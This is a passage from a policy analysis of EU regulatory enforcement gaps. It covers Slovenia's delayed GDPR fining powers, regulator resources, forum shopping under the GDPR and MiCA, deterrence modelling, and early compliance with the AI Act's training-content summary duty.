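During the gap, Slovenia's Information Commissioner (Informacijski pooblaščenec) could use its powers under Article 58 of the GDPR to demand information, inspect premises, and order a company to change or stop what it was doing with people's data. It could not use its power under the same article to impose fines. The commissioner's annual report for 2019, *Letno poročilo Informacijskega pooblaščenca za leto 2019*, explains that Slovenia treats such fines as penalties for minor offences and had no procedure for imposing the GDPR's fines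 that way until the new law passed.

Slovenia's commissioner did impose fines under the surviving parts of the country's 2004 data protection act. In 2019 it opened 139 minor-offence proceedings and issued 44 fines and 21 reprimands, mostly for unlawful processing or poor security. The figures in this table come from its reports for 2019 and 2023.

| Year | Inspection cases | Minor-offence proceedings opened | What the commissioner could fine |
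|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 655 | 105 | Breaches of the 2004 act |
| 2018 | 1,029 | 101 | From 25 May, mainly breaches of the parts of the act that survived |
| 2019 | 1,183 | 139 | The same |
| 2023 | 972 | 111 | GDPR breaches committed after 26 January 2023; for older conduct, breaches of the surviving parts |

The gap does not show in these totals, since the commissioner opened more proceedings in 2019 than in 2017. But it could not fine organisations for some very common breaches. Inspectors often found that organisations had not told people how they would use their data, and the commissioner wrote in 2019 that it would be able to fine them for this once the new law was in force.

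The commissioner's power to give orders made up for part of the loss. Of the 332 inspection proceedings it closed in 2019, 133 ended because the organisation had fixed the problem. But an order is useless against a breach that is already over, such as when a hospital employee looks once at a neighbour's medical file, and the commissioner closed another 51 proceedings for this reason. It could still fine a one-off breach if it violated a part of the 2004 act that remained in force, but it had no penalty for one that violated only the GDPR.

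According to Informacijski pooblaščenec's *Letno poročilo 2023*, the new law let the commissioner open proceedings over GDPR breaches only if they took place after 26 January 2023. For earlier conduct, it still had to rely on the surviving parts of the 2004 act. A company that had broken only the GDPR, and had stopped by that date, therefore could never be fined. The commissioner also sometimes struggled to work out which law was milder for the offender. It opened fewer proceedings in 2023 than it would have if the new law had already applied in 2022.

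The delay also hurt organisations that wanted to demonstrate their compliance. The GDPR provides for certification by accredited bodies, but Slovenia could not start accrediting them before its new data protection law. Similarly, a state without a notifying authority cannot approve notified bodies for AI.

In 2022, about four years into the gap, the Commission sent Slovenia two reasoned opinions over its failure to implement the GDPR properly, including the information commissioner's lack of corrective powers. Horvat Kous, in *Slovenia finally adopts a new Data Protection Act*, thinks this pressure may have helped get the law passed, but allows for other explanations. The commissioner, Informacijski pooblaščenec, confirmed in its report for 2022 that it could not punish GDPR breaches that year either.

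### Portugal, Greece, Belgium and Spain

Portugal and Greece both passed their GDPR laws in August 2019, about fifteen months late, but their data protection authorities had already issued fines. Portugal's authority fined a hospital €400,000 in 2018 for giving too many people access to patient records, and Greece's fined the accounting firm PwC €150,000 in July 2019 over its handling of employees' data. Both evidently considered the GDPR and their existing national law a sufficient basis for a fine.

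Slovenia could not impose fines under the GDPR while two other late states could, probably because their national procedures differed. The GDPR expressly gives each national authority the power to fine, but that was not enough in Slovenia. The AI Act has no such provision, so a late state is more likely to be unable to fine, like Slovenia, than able to, like Portugal.

Belgium passed the law creating its new data protection authority on time, in December 2017, but its parliament did not appoint the authority's directors until spring 2019. In May 2019 the authority imposed its first fine, of €2,000, on a mayor who had used residents' email addresses for an election campaign.

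Spain missed the 6 May 2018 deadline for a related directive on personal data handled by police and prosecutors. The Commission sent its first letter on 20 July that year. It later asked the EU's Court of Justice to impose a lump sum of about €15.5 million and a daily penalty of €89,548.20, according to CDE Almería's *Spain is ordered to pay a lump sum of € 15 million*.

Spain argued that "very exceptional institutional circumstances" had prevented it from legislating. Its government had no majority and could deal only with day-to-day business until a new one was formed, GRC World Forums reports. In February 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union nevertheless ordered Spain to pay €15 million plus €89,000 for each further day of delay (*Judgment in Case C-658/19 Commission v Spain* (2021)). The court had never before imposed both a lump sum and a daily penalty in such a case. The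 daily penalty would have come to more than €32 million over a year. Spain passed the missing law in May 2021.

The excuse resembles the elections and lapsed bills that have delayed AI supervisors, and it did not work. But the judges could fine Spain in the first case only because the law was a directive. Slovenia was late with both laws, and it was slower with its GDPR law, which carried no such risk. It had not yet transposed the police directive in April 2020 but had done so by 2022, when its GDPR law was still missing. That may be a coincidence, although it is what one would expect if governments deal first with delays that can get them fined.

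### Money and staff

The authorities expected a shortage of resources. They jointly asked governments for enough money and staff before the GDPR applied, and in autumn 2017 the British and Dutch authorities publicly asked for more, according to IAPP's *Some EU DPAs increasingly desperate for GDPR resourcing*.

In May 2018, the month the GDPR began to apply, Reuters surveyed data protection authorities. Of the 24 that replied, 17 said they lacked the necessary funding or would initially lack the powers to do their job (Insurance Journal (2018)). Eleven of the 17 expected to get what they needed later, and only five authorities said their laws and funding were fully in place, according to MediaPost's *A Slow Start*. PYMNTS reports that many lacked powers because their governments had not yet updated national law.

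The figure of 17 combines authorities that said they lacked powers with others that said they lacked resources. An authority that wants a bigger budget has a reason to sound unprepared. But some shortages were easy to see. Italy's authority had 122 staff and said it needed 300, while Britain's had 620.

Authorities have received more money since then. *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023) reports that budgets were rising and that authorities in the European Economic Area had a combined €326.7 million in 2022. But the authorities do not seem to have caught up with their work. In 2020 the browser maker Brave found that only five of 28 authorities had more than ten specialists examining the technology industry. It also claimed that authorities hesitated to act even in clear cases because they could not afford the court battles (ITPro's *Understaffed data regulators putting GDPR at risk of collapse*).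 Brave competes with Google and has an interest in tougher enforcement, but that interest is fairly unlikely to have distorted a simple count of specialists.

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) studied the problem at the Commission's request and published its findings in June 2024. Between June 2022 and June 2023, it held 70 interviews with representatives of the authorities in all 27 member states (Riehle 2024, *GDPR in Practice*). Most authorities reported many complaints, a growing workload and too little staff and money (FRA, *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement*). The interviewees again had an interest in reporting a shortage, and interviews cannot show how much enforcement the shortage prevented. But authorities had now been making the same complaint for five years, in states that had been on time as well as in those that had been late.

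In Slovenia, each inspector received an average of 61 inspection cases in 2017, before the GDPR applied, and 92 in 2018. The average fell to 74 in 2019 after the authority hired more inspectors. The authority was still short of resources after it gained its full powers in 2023. In 2024 it had 45 employees, the fewest since 2019. Informacijski pooblaščenec's *Letno poročilo za leto 2024* describes an authority at the edge of its capacity that keeps receiving new tasks under EU digital laws. The authority's budget is €3.6 million for 2026, with €3.9 million planned for 2027 (CMS).

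Germany estimates 43 AI posts at the Bundesnetzagentur, about as many as the whole Slovenian authority has, for roughly 40 times as many inhabitants. Other German authorities share the AI work, and AI may draw far fewer complaints than cameras and leaked files. But the Slovenian experience suggests that complaints can rise quickly once people have heard of a law. The commissioner handled 57% more inspection cases in 2018 than in 2017, and attributed the increase to greater public awareness after heavy media coverage of the GDPR (Informacijski pooblaščenec).

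### How rarely a case ends in a fine

Data protection authorities had imposed €7.1 billion in GDPR fines by 10 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR Fines and Data Breach Survey 2026* (2026). This total includes fines that companies are still contesting. Ireland, where many large American technology companies have their European headquarters, accounts for €4.04 billion of it.

The annual figures imply that roughly three-fifths of the total value of GDPR fines dates from the last three years. *Total Fines Imposed by EU Privacy Regulators Dropped in 2024* reports that fines fell by a third in 2024, to about €1.2 billion. This was the first annual fall, and almost all of it was due to a single €1.2 billion fine on Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2023. The total for 2025 was again about €1.2 billion (Digital Watch's *GDPR violation reports surge across Europe in 2025, study finds*).

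The Austrian campaign group noyb, which brings many complaints itself, analysed the European Data Protection Board's statistics for 2018 to 2023 and found that on average 1.3% of cases before the authorities led to a fine (noyb's *Europese Dag van de Privacy* (2025)). noyb contrasted this with the 3.7 million speeding tickets Spain issued in 2022, but the comparison is weak because a speed camera records a proven offence, whereas a complaint about data may turn out to be unfounded.

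Authorities can object that fines are a poor measure of their work, and the Slovenian figures support this. The commissioner closed 332 proceedings in 2019 and found no breach in 148 of them. In the 133 where the organisation fixed the problem, the complainant may well have got what they wanted, but a count of fines would leave these cases out. The commissioner also finds that most organisations correct a problem before a formal order is needed, often because they had not known the rules in detail.

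A respectable fine rate proves little about an authority's powers. In 2019, Slovenia's commissioner could not impose any fines under Article 83 of the GDPR. Yet the country's 44 fines that year equalled 3.7% of its 1,183 inspection cases, almost three times noyb's European average, although the two percentages may not count cases in the same way.

But the objection has limits. In a noyb survey, 67.4% of data protection professionals said that a fine on their own company would push decision-makers towards more compliance (Decision Marketing's *Revealed*). If they are right, an authority that hardly ever fines gives up one of its better ways to improve compliance, even if it gets many individual problems fixed. Authorities were also lenient in the cross-border cases they did decide. *5 years GDPR crisis* reports that, by late 2022, 64% of the 159 measures in the Board's register were reprimands.

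Speed is probably a fairer test than the number of fines, because complainants need a decision whether they win or lose. Austrian law gives the country's authority six months, but noyb's chair, Max Schrems, says it often takes three years or more, even over something as simple as an illegal cookie banner (noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU*). Schrems often files complaints and is hardly neutral, but it is easy to check whether the authority missed a deadline.

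### Comparing late states with punctual ones

Some data protection authorities lacked powers until their parliaments acted, which took about fifteen months in Portugal and Greece and almost five years in Slovenia. Many shortages of resources have now lasted eight years, with no definite end date.

Enforcement did pick up across the EU. The Slovenian commissioner took part in cross-border cases that produced one final decision in 2019, 291 in 2023 and 138 in 2024. But even authorities with full powers needed several years to finish the big cases. This suggests that a state appointing its AI supervisor in 2027 should not expect major decisions before the end of the decade.

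Slovenia's own enforcement recovered more slowly. The new law gave the commissioner the power to fine for GDPR breaches, but some of its procedural rules were so unclear that the responsible ministry set up a working group to assess them. The commissioner completed 145 minor-offence proceedings in 2024, slightly more than the 139 it opened in 2019, although completed and opened cases are not directly comparable. Its activity had returned to roughly the old level, with no sign of an increase to make up for the lost years.

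Too few states passed their laws late for anyone to separate the effect of the delay on enforcement from other causes. Austria passed its GDPR law in 2017, well before the deadline, but has the slow procedures that Schrems complains about. Spain's main GDPR law was more than six months late, yet its authority became one of the most active in the EU. Fines also depend heavily on which companies have their headquarters in a country, and a state that passed its law late may already have had a weaker authority.

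Comparing Slovenia before and after its data protection authority's powers changed is more informative, because the authority itself and most of its tasks stayed the same. Even there, the pandemic, staff shortages and a growing number of foreign cases make the effect of the new powers harder to isolate. The clearest effect of the delay is that some breaches committed before 26 January 2023 can never lead to a GDPR fine.

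A state's record under the GDPR does not reliably predict its record under the AI Act. Greece and Belgium were late under both laws, but Slovenia, the slowest under the GDPR, was among the nine states that had both kinds of AI authority by June 2026.

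## Whether companies choose the country with the weakest supervisor

If one country has a working AI supervisor and its neighbour has none, a company might prefer the neighbour. Lawyers call this *forum shopping*: choosing a place of establishment, or of approval, because its authority seems lenient, slow or weak. It only works under certain conditions:

1. One authority's decision, or its failure to decide, must bind or protect the company across the EU. Otherwise the company still faces the authorities everywhere else it sells.
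2. The company must be able to choose that authority, for example by putting its headquarters there.
3. The authorities must differ in a way the company can predict before it commits itself.

Even when all of this holds, a company in a lenient country may have gone there for other reasons.

### The GDPR's one-stop shop

Under the GDPR, when a company's use of data affects people in several member states, one national authority takes the lead. This is usually called the "one-stop-shop" (McCann FitzGerald, *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*). The lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its main establishment, normally its central administration in the EU. The Irish authority therefore leads on an Austrian's complaint about Facebook, whose EU headquarters is in Dublin.

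The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board votes, and the lead authority must follow the result. The other authorities can toughen a draft this way, but they have much less influence until there is one, so a company gains more from a slow lead authority than from a lenient one.

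A company can't simply name its lead authority. In January 2019 the French authority, CNIL, fined Google €50 million without handing the case to the Irish authority, because Google's Irish headquarters did not yet decide how Google used the data involved. The next day, as Google had already planned, its Irish company took over responsibility for European users' data.

TikTok changed supervisors in the middle of a case. It had no EU headquarters when the Dutch authority began to investigate its treatment of children's data in 2020, so any national authority could act. TikTok then set up its main establishment in Ireland. The Dutch authority could then rule only on a breach that had already ended, and it fined TikTok €750,000 for having given Dutch children a privacy statement in English. It left the rest of the case to the Irish authority. Ireland later fined TikTok €345 million over children's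 data and €530 million over transfers to China, so the move did not spare it large fines.

### What Ireland and Luxembourg did with their cases

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead GDPR supervisor for Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and X, and Luxembourg's authority is the lead for Amazon. Ireland accounts for about 57% of all GDPR fines by value, according to DLA Piper, but this doesn't prove that its authority is strict, because the maximum fine rises with a company's turnover.

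The best evidence on speed comes from complaints that noyb filed on 25 May 2018, the GDPR's first day, accusing several companies of forcing users to consent to the use of their data. The complaint about Google went to France and led, together with a similar French complaint, to CNIL's fine less than eight months later. Those about Facebook and Instagram went to Ireland, which circulated its first draft decision in October 2021 and finished at the end of 2022, four years and seven months after the complaints. The comparison isn't perfect, since CNIL could decide alone and Ireland had to consult other countries' regulators, but Ireland took more than three years to send them a first draft.

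Luxembourg's authority was somewhat faster. A French group complained about Amazon's targeted advertising in the same week of May 2018, and the authority fined Amazon €746 million in July 2021. Amazon contested the fine in court.

On severity, the Board's binding decisions allow a direct comparison between what Ireland proposed and what it had to impose:

| Irish case | Fine in the draft | Final fine |
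|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, information for users (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, legal basis for advertising (2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Instagram, legal basis for advertising (2023) | €18–23 million | €180 million |
| Facebook, data transfers to the United States (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

The final fines total €1.8 billion, compared with at most €109 million in the drafts. Part of the increase came from a legal disagreement. Ireland had accepted that Facebook could rely on its contract with users to show them personalised advertising, but the other authorities had not, so they found more breaches to punish. Ireland also challenged in court the Board's instruction to investigate Meta's use of data further, and lost in January 2025.

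Without the other authorities' intervention, Ireland's €4.04 billion in fines would be about €2.3 billion, still about three times the Amazon fine. The disagreements also seem to have faded. No other authority objected to Ireland's drafts when it fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in 2025. A company choosing a country in 2019 could perhaps have expected the Irish authority to be mild, but it would have had little reason to expect that by 2025.

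The EU has since legislated on the delays, which McCann FitzGerald attribute partly to national differences in procedure. If that is right, a slow authority is not necessarily unwilling to act. The Parliament and the Council adopted a procedural regulation on 26 November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*), and it will apply from 2 April 2027 (Arthur Cox, 2025). The legislators' deal gives authorities 15 months to complete an investigation, with up to 12 more in complex cases, and 12 months where simple cooperation is enough (Eubelius, *New European GDPR procedural rules for cross-border cases on the way*). Ireland's first draft in the Facebook case would have missed even the 27-month maximum by more than a year. If authorities keep to the limits, a company will gain much less from having a slow lead authority.

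### Why the companies were already there

None of this shows that companies went to Ireland because of its data protection authority. Apple opened in Cork in 1980, Google chose Dublin in 2003 and Facebook followed in 2008, all before the Commission proposed the one-stop shop in 2012. Low corporate tax and an English-speaking workforce explain these choices well enough, and tax probably explains Amazon's move to Luxembourg in the early 2000s too.

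Companies that arrived later provide better evidence. OpenAI announced its Dublin office in September 2023, four months after Ireland imposed the €1.2 billion fine on Meta. OpenAI's Irish company took over responsibility for European users in February 2024, which made the Irish authority the lead, and the Italian authority later sent it what remained of its own ChatGPT investigation. A company looking for the mildest data protection authority in 2023 would surely have found a milder one than Ireland's. OpenAI may well have wanted one lead authority instead of 27, which it could have had with a headquarters in any EU country.

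### Crypto licences from Malta

Crypto-asset licensing is a cleaner test because companies already knew the rules when they had to apply for new licences. It is also much easier to file an application in a convenient country than to put a headquarters with thousands of employees there. The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has applied to service providers since 30 December 2024. Under MiCA, a trading platform licensed by one national authority can "passport" its services to the whole EU, so each authority can grant access to the entire single market, as Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations* points out.

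In January 2025, the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's financial markets regulator, published guidance on how national authorities should handle licence applications, partly to prevent regulatory arbitrage, in which companies exploit differences between supervisors (ESMA, 2025). That June, Reuters quoted a senior regulatory official who wondered how one of the EU's smallest countries could approve so many licences so quickly, according to CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process*.

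By then, ESMA had begun a fast-track review of a single licence that the Malta Financial Services Authority had given to an unnamed company. Low (2025) summarises the July 2025 findings in *ESMA Peer Review Finds Malta's MFSA Rushed Crypto Firm Authorisation Under MiCA*. The reviewers concluded that "several material issues remained unresolved at the time of the authorisation", including earlier enforcement cases against the company. They also found that the Maltese authority had not looked closely enough at the company's growth plans, conflicts of interest, governance, and IT and custody risks. They asked why it had not made the company fix these problems before the licence took effect.

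They rated the licensing process as only "partially" meeting expectations, but gave the authority full marks for its staff and set-up. The authority had recruited crypto specialists and still granted a licence too early. A company that wants an easy supervisor doesn't need an enforcement vacuum, and may even prefer to avoid one, because a missing authority can't issue a licence.

MFSA (2025) replied that it was largely meeting expectations overall and that Malta had adopted its own crypto framework early, in 2018. That early start offers an innocent explanation for some of the speed and some of the applications. ESMA examined one licence, and its reviewers did not try to find out why the company had applied in Malta.

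In September 2025 the French, Austrian and Italian regulators (AMF, FMA and Consob) warned of "opportunistic choices between jurisdictions" in their *European crypto-asset markets' framework* and asked for ESMA to license and supervise the significant providers directly. They accepted that serving the EU from one member state is "legitimate in itself", but argued that it encourages supervisors to compete. They also noted that the ten largest platforms handle 90% of crypto trading, so a few licensing decisions affect most of the market. According to CryptoSlate's *France moves to block crypto firms*, Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, the head of the AMF, said that companies were seeking out countries with looser standards, and France indicated that it might challenge some passports.

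These regulators may resent losing companies to Malta, but they were asking to give up their own powers over the largest providers, which is an unusual request for regulators trying to protect their authority. The larger problem is that their paper neither counts nor names the companies that chose a country for its leniency.

The Commission proposed in December 2025 that ESMA should supervise all providers with a MiCA licence (Regulation Tomorrow, *Commission proposes legislative package aimed at market integration and EU level supervision*, 2025). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) traces the renewed debate over ESMA's powers to the Maltese review. National governments were less keen on the proposal, and Luxembourg's finance minister, Gilles Roth, called the efficiency gains "highly questionable" and objected to the cost of two layers of supervision (Agence Europe, *MISP package divided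 over ESMA's future role*).

In October 2026 the Council settled on a narrower version, in which only the most significant cross-border providers would move to ESMA immediately (The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026)). The European Central Bank argued in November for moving all of them, and considers MiCA's current test of significance, an average of 15 million active EU users over a year, too crude to capture the risks (CryptoDesk's *La BCE veut placer les grandes plateformes crypto sous la supervision* (2026)). The Council still has to negotiate with the Parliament. If the Council's version is adopted, smaller companies will still be able to choose their supervisor.

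### Why headquarters matter less under the AI Act

Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act has no general one-stop shop for AI systems, as Marcelin also points out. A market surveillance authority can act on a system sold in its territory, wherever the provider is based. A chatbot maker in Athens that sells to German shops has to deal with the Bundesnetzagentur even if Greece never appoints a supervisor. The legislators evidently expected several authorities to pursue the same company, because Article 99 requires each authority to take into account fines that others have already imposed for the same infringement.

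A strict authority's decision can also affect other states. If the authority finds that a system breaks the rules and endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and the company doesn't fix the problem, it can restrict or withdraw the system at home. It must inform the Commission and the other states if the problem goes beyond its territory. If nobody objects within three months (30 days for a prohibited practice), the measure counts as justified and the other states must restrict the system too. Otherwise, the Commission decides. A state with no supervisor would have nobody to carry out the measure, but the company would still lose most of its market.

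Under the AI Act, one active authority can start a case for the whole EU. This nearly reverses the incentive under the GDPR, where one slow authority can hold up such a case. For a company that sells throughout the EU, whether any large market has a strong supervisor therefore matters more than which country has the weakest one.

Some advantages of a weak home country remain:

- **Inspections.** French officials can't search an office in Athens without Greek help, and a missing authority can't give any. They can still restrict the system in France if the company withholds its documents.
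- **Double punishment.** The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bars a second criminal penalty for the same conduct. In 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about Volkswagen's diesel cars, that a final German fine of €1 billion could rule out an Italian one of €5 million. A company might therefore welcome a small, early fine from a mild authority. But the facts must be the same, and a Greek fine for sales in Greece would probably not cover sales in Germany.

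A company that sells in only one country gains the most if that country has no supervisor, because no foreign authority has a reason to investigate it. But an Austrian start-up with Austrian customers hasn't chosen where it is supervised, so it benefits by chance, at least until it expands abroad.

Companies also can't predict how strict enforcement will be from the lack of a supervisor. Austria and Greece will presumably appoint one eventually, and nobody knows how strict it will be. Moving a headquarters is a decision for a decade or more, so it is a poor response to a gap that may close next year.

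### Where a company can still choose

The clearest choice companies still have is which notified body to use. A maker can generally apply to any notified body that covers its type of system, in any member state, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. Makers can compare prices, waiting times and reputations before applying. This comes closer to meeting the conditions for forum shopping than anything else in the Act.

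In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested the EU's system for approving medical devices by posing as the makers of a hip implant that did not exist. They reported that some notified bodies were prepared to approve the fake implant, although its design was based on a real one that the manufacturer had recalled because it shed metal into patients' bodies. The EU tightened its rules on medical devices in 2017.

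Under the AI Act the problem should be smaller, because most providers of the high-risk systems in Annex III assess their own products. Notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. If police or migration authorities will use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority assesses it, so the provider can't choose its assessor. The Commission can also investigate a notified body whose competence is in doubt. There is no evidence yet either way, because the first of these high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027.

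A company can also choose among regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which an authority supervises the development and testing of a new system. A participant that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is safe from administrative fines under the Act, although it remains liable for any damage. Taking part is supposed to have the same legal effects across the EU, and the authority's final report counts in the company's favour when others assess the system. Because a start-up would be volunteering for close supervision for a limited time, it would more likely look for fast admission and good advice than for relaxed supervisors, though it could do the latter. A country with no authority is poorly placed to provide that admission and advice.

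The location of a provider's legal representative matters least. Providers from outside the EU must appoint one for high-risk systems and for most general-purpose models. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform with no EU establishment comes under the authority of the country where its representative is based. The AI Act has no such general rule. The representative keeps documents and answers authorities' questions, but any state where the system is on sale can still act. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models wherever the representative is based.

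### How strong the case for forum shopping is

The noyb complaints and the four raised fines show that a company's lead authority made a large difference to it in the GDPR's early years. The Maltese review shows that one authority can let a company into the whole EU market too early. None of this evidence shows that a company chose its authority for either reason, and a company that did so would be unlikely to admit it.

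Some crypto companies plausibly chose the country with the weakest supervisor. The best proof would be applications that one authority approved after another had refused them, or after companies had withdrawn them from another authority that asked difficult questions. The same check would work for notified bodies under the AI Act, and somebody should start keeping records of such applications before December 2027.

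Companies are unlikely to move their headquarters to countries without an AI supervisor. They would gain little protection in their other markets, and they would have no local authority to ask what the rules require, a problem Danish employers complained about.

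## How firms behave while enforcement is uncertain

A company can benefit from a missing supervisor by putting off compliance, without moving to another country. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the company expects to happen later.

### The expected fine

In the standard model of deterrence, a company compares the cost of complying with the expected fine, F × p, where F is the size of the fine and p is the chance that an authority detects the breach and imposes the fine. Lawmakers can therefore deter companies by making fines larger or more likely. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, take this trade-off from the law-and-economics scholars Polinsky and Shavell and note that the GDPR emphasises large fines. The AI Act also emphasises large fines.

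An enforcement vacuum adds two more uncertainties:

expected fine = F × p × a × r

Here a is the chance that an authority with the necessary powers is in place before the limitation period ends, and r is the share of the breach that the authority may lawfully punish. That share is below 1 if the state had no penalties in force for part of the breach.

The numbers below are illustrative. The fine is €15 million, the chance of detection is 10%, and compliance costs €1 million.

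| Situation | a | r | Expected fine | Does compliance pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and penalties in place | 1 | 1 | €1.5 million | Yes |
| Even odds that a supervisor arrives in time | 0.5 | 1 | €0.75 million | No |
| Supervisor certain to arrive, half the breach punishable | 1 | 0.5 | €0.75 million | No |
| Even odds, half the breach punishable | 0.5 | 0.5 | €0.375 million | No |

With these numbers, compliance stops paying once a × r drops below two-thirds. A late penalty law can do more damage than a late supervisor. If an authority can punish only 31 days of a 242-day breach, r is about 0.13 and the expected fine is €0.19 million, even if the authority is certain to arrive. (This assumes that the fine shrinks in proportion to the days, which the Act doesn't require.)

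Besides fines, a company that ignores the rule risks lawsuits from competitors and the loss of customers, even if the state has not appointed a supervisor. Suppose it also faces a 10% chance of losing a contract worth €3 million in profit. This adds €0.3 million to the €0.75 million in the second row, for a total of €1.05 million, which is slightly more than the €1 million cost of compliance. With no prospect of a supervisor, these other expected losses alone would have to reach €1 million to justify complying.

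The 10% is probably too high. If p were 1.3%, noyb's average for data protection cases, the expected fine would be only about €0.2 million. Even with a supervisor in place, then, fines alone may not give firms enough reason to comply with an expensive duty.

The formula also leaves out what can happen after a company decides to wait. The company may still have to spend the €1 million once a supervisor is in place, so waiting often only postpones the cost. But the rule may also change in the meantime. Companies that put off preparing for the high-risk rules on hiring and education gained 16 months when the AI Omnibus postponed those rules, and they may now expect further delays.

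Some organisations don't make this calculation because they are unable to comply, for reasons a bigger expected fine would not fix. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of earlier research, describes interviews in which 23% of Polish municipal offices said they could not confirm general compliance, citing problems such as a lack of training and small budgets.

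### Websites after the GDPR

Most websites load code from outside technology vendors, such as advertising exchanges and Google Analytics, and these vendors often receive data about visitors. The GDPR requires companies to limit the personal data they process, so dropping vendors is one way to move towards compliance. Johnson and colleagues selected the 2,000 most popular sites in each EU country, the United States and Canada, as well as the 2,000 most popular worldwide. They scanned 27,303 sites up to 14 times between May and December 2018, posing as a visitor from France.

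The average site had 14.5 vendors just before the GDPR began to apply on 25 May and 12.4 a week later, a fall of 15%. About three-quarters of the fall happened within days of the deadline. By the end of the year the average had returned to its earlier level, although sites still used 6% fewer advertising vendors, the type that regulators had criticised most.

The rebound is what the model predicts if companies first feared fines and then noticed that none came. According to the study, regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. But the researchers offer this explanation only as speculation. Caution is warranted because they had just one scan from before the deadline and no unaffected group of sites for comparison. Vendor use had also been growing by about 6% a year, which could account for roughly a fifth of the rebound. Only a third of the connections that sites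 had cut were back by December, so most of the growth came from sites adding vendors they had not used before.

The initial fall is more informative because websites reacted sharply to a date, before any authority had shown what it would do. They also seem to have reacted to the size of the possible fine. Sites with a small share of EU visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly EU visitors. The GDPR's maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a mostly American site risked as large a fine as a European one of the same size but had less to lose by dropping vendors for Europeans.

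The evidence from comparing strict and lenient countries is weaker. The researchers measured strictness with a 2008 survey of 4,835 organisations that handled personal data, in which Germany and Sweden ranked strictest and Bulgaria and Greece most lenient. Sites under strict authorities added back fewer vendors, but the differences were modest. Strictness alone had no statistically significant effect once the researchers controlled for the sites' other characteristics.

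A later French case shows the effect of a more credible threat of enforcement. The data protection authority, CNIL, published detailed rules on cookies in October 2020, fined Google and Amazon that December, and said it would enforce the rules from April 2021. In the four weeks around that deadline, vendor use fell by another 3.6%, mostly within a single week. The effect was small, but sites had already been cutting vendors for months.

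### German privacy policies

The GDPR requires privacy policies to contain certain information and to put it in "clear and plain language". An official can check the first requirement against a list but must use judgement to assess the second. *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024) models an authority with little money that checks only what is easy to prove, and companies that adjust to this. The paper tests the model on 585,329 privacy policies that 75,683 German firms posted between 2014 and 2021.

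After the GDPR took effect, the privacy policies covered about 50% more topics and contained almost 80% more of the required kind of information, but they did not become easier to read. One standard readability score got 4% worse, and another improved by 0.4%. The same researchers later tried 33 scores, and 22 showed a decline (Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer (2026), in *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance*). Because Germany has no official minimum readability score, they also used minimums from American rules on insurance contracts. Fewer than 30% of the policies would have met the Texas standard.

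Each German state has its own data protection authority, so budgets can be compared under the same law. In 2018 they ranged from roughly €5 to €44 per firm in the state. Readability fell by about 4%, and slightly less where the authority had more money. By the study's estimate, going from the lowest budget to the highest would have reduced the fall by less than one percentage point. This result is significant only at the 10% level, a loose standard, and appears with only one of the two readability scores. Budgets made no measurable difference to how much information firms disclosed.

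Gambato and colleagues conclude that firms comply if they can reasonably expect active enforcement. The budget results are consistent with that conclusion but too weak to establish it on their own. The gap between disclosure and readability is much larger and supports the narrower claim that firms did what an official could easily check. But that gap might have a simpler cause, since a policy that has to disclose more is harder to keep readable.

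Under the AI Act, p therefore probably varies a lot between duties, even for the same company and authority. Companies will be more tempted to spend less on risk management than to leave a notice off a chatbot, because anyone can see whether the notice is there, but few outsiders can tell whether the risk management is any good.

At most, the two studies show how companies behave when an authority lacks resources or hesitates to act. Neither covers a real vacuum, because nearly all the authorities concerned existed and could act. The Slovenian websites in Johnson and colleagues' sample would be a closer test, since Slovenia's authority could not impose GDPR fines in 2018.

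### Compliance with the AI Act so far

The best evidence on the AI Act concerns the duty of general-purpose model providers to publish a summary of their training content. The duty applied to new models from August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it. Because the summaries must be public, researchers could look for them instead of relying on companies' own accounts. This makes the search more reliable than a survey, particularly one by a firm that sells compliance services and gains from reporting that its customers are unprepared.

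For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched providers' websites, model pages and technical reports for the training-content summaries the Act requires. They checked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI first and found none. By 20 January 2026, almost six months after the duty began, they had found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. Microsoft had published a similar document for its Phi-4 model without calling it a summary under the Act. The researchers scored all five documents on up to 242 points, and Microsoft's scored lowest by a wide margin.

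Some of the missing summaries were not yet due because older models had a later deadline, but many of the large providers had released updated models since the duty began. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rule required.

In August 2026, five days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 public summaries and thought that 20 were still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026)). An undated page on the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* project puts the number missing at 46, so the rate of compliance is uncertain. The increase from four summaries to 39 is much clearer. Its timing suggests that many companies were waiting for the enforcement date, as websites had waited for theirs, although some of the increase must come from new models and from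 providers getting used to the official template, which the Commission had published only nine days before the duty began.

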